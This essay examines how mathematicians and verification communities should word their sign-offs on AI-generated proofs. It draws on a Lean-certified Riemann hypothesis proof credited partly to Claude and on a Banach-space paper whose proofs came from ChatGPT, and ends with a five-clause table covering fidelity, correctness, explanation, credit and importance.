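Andrew Granville told Nature that what Alpöge released "is garbled" and that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible exposition before announcing anything, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Omni's *AI-chefen* specifies that Granville meant the four-page account. The Lean certificate covers the code, so it doesn't address his criticism. He has a good case on explanation, because a reader of those four pages couldn't reconstruct the argument and their author wasn't sure they made sense. His demand that the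 exposition come first is more doubtful. Within six days of the release, other people had checked the code, published a partial exposition and cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which they couldn't have done if the files had stayed on Alpöge's computer. A fair compromise might have been to release the code as it was, without the summary Alpöge couldn't vouch for.

The same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a different approach to the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement led him to release it. Off the Kuff quotes Masullo as saying the draft was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". Alpöge had vouched for a proof he couldn't fully explain. Masullo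 could presumably explain every page of his draft, but he would not vouch that it proved the theorem. Brian Conrad, who called Alpöge's release outrageous, found Masullo's draft credible and without major gaps, but he was also Masullo's thesis adviser.

Someone defending a proof also has to be available for questions. Terence Tao pointed out that the Riemann proof at least has a human author to consult. In the first days, however, Anthropic declined to comment and didn't make that author available to reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He may well have been talking to mathematicians in private, but a public sign-off should tell readers where to send an objection.

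### "We hereby certify"

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof, in a text reproduced by IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). The text's central sentence begins "We hereby certify" and covers "both the statement and the proof". This language is much firmer than that of James Maynard of Oxford, who had told a reporter a day earlier that his own confidence was "98 or 99 percent". The communities also listed the grounds for their certificate, so a reader can challenge each one separately.

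The word "both" commits them to fidelity as well as correctness. For fidelity, they state that experts in Lean and number theory have carefully vetted Mathlib's definition, but they don't name the experts. It is even less clear who "we" are, because a community has no fixed membership or office and the statement carries no individual signatures. If someone later found an error, the two organizations that endorsed the certificate, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, would be responsible for seeing that it was withdrawn. Both organizations also have an interest in people trusting Lean, which is a reason to want outside signatures too.

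The certificate also assigns credit, perhaps unintentionally. It refers to "Alpöge's proof", congratulates "him on this achievement" and never mentions Claude. None of the four checks behind it could show who found the argument, and Alpöge himself credited Claude with the decisive steps. A more careful draft would have referred to "the proof that Alpöge released".

Andrew Sutherland's log is more modest and in some ways better. It carries his name and the time of its last update (16:10 UTC on 22 November, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*), so readers can tell what he had and hadn't confirmed by then. Michael Rubinstein gave a second named opinion. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he replicated the checks and found no errors.

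### What the Banach-space authors sign

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) presents five results about Banach spaces, which are spaces of vectors or functions with a well-behaved notion of length. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated essentially all the proofs, and Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva checked and edited them by hand, without formal verification. They take responsibility in the older sense, "for the final text and the mathematical correctness". They hold that authorship and responsibility must stay with people who understand a result well enough "to explain it, defend it, and correct it when necessary".

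They appear to have met this standard themselves. Four of the proofs needed only small corrections, such as fixing a misattributed theorem or a step wrongly described as immediate. The fifth, about 50 pages long, had the right structure but was incomplete, and they had to reorganize it and write out arguments that the model had only indicated.

Their most instructive decision was not to sign off on one of the model's proofs. The model gave two different proofs of their first theorem, which says that any infinite-dimensional complex space contains infinitely many vectors of length 1 whose distances from one another all exceed some fixed number greater than 1, even after the vectors are rotated by complex numbers. They printed the proof they had checked and put the other on the project's website, with a note that it had not had the same scrutiny. The theorem needs only one proof, so admitting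 this did not weaken their result.

Their standard suits a paper of this size. They compare an unexplained proof to AI-written software that nobody has ever understood. People can inspect such software line by line and still be unable to maintain it. But if people may take responsibility only for results they can explain, nobody could have taken responsibility for the Riemann proof by early December, even for the computer checks. It makes more sense to keep their requirement for authors and let certifiers sign for less, provided the certifiers state what they are signing for.

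People who explain a proof in print need to be just as specific, since readers will assume they have also verified it. That assumption would have been unsafe for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Gamburd wrote in September that no human was publicly known to have read all 166 pages. Someone explaining such a proof can honestly write, "We describe how the argument runs and have not verified that it is correct."

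### A sign-off in five clauses

A candid signer can address the five things from the opening section separately and leave out any they can't support. The second column below suggests wording. The last column covers the original Riemann proof and counts public statements by named people or bodies. The statements on importance are opinions. Maynard told Nature that the proof could rank among the "absolute pinnacles" of mathematics once people properly understand it, and Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called the announcement one of "historic significance". His institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk.

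| What the clause covers | What a candid signer can say | Evidence it needs | Who had signed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | "I have read this formal statement and its definitions, and they express the Riemann hypothesis." | A reading by named experts, known equivalents, and a tool's comparison with the trusted statement | The Lean and Mathlib communities, endorsed by two organizations; no individual experts named |
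| Correctness | "These checkers accepted this version, using only these axioms. I will withdraw this statement if that proves wrong." | Fixed files, dated logs, and checks that outsiders can repeat | The same communities; Sutherland and Rubinstein for their own checks; Alpöge, as author |
| Explanation | "I can explain these parts of the argument and not those." | An account matched to the code, and answers to unexpected questions | Nobody for the whole proof; Rubinstein, Holtz and the Zagreb team had published accounts of it; Alpöge disclaimed mastery |
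| Credit | "I contributed this, the model contributed that, and we drew on this earlier work." | Records of the sessions, the model's version, and a literature search by a specialist | Alpöge, for his own account of what he and Claude did; no independent confirmation |
| Importance | "In my judgment this matters, for these reasons." | Consequences that others can examine, and later use of the methods | Maynard and Bridson, as personal opinions; no prize decision from the Clay Institute |
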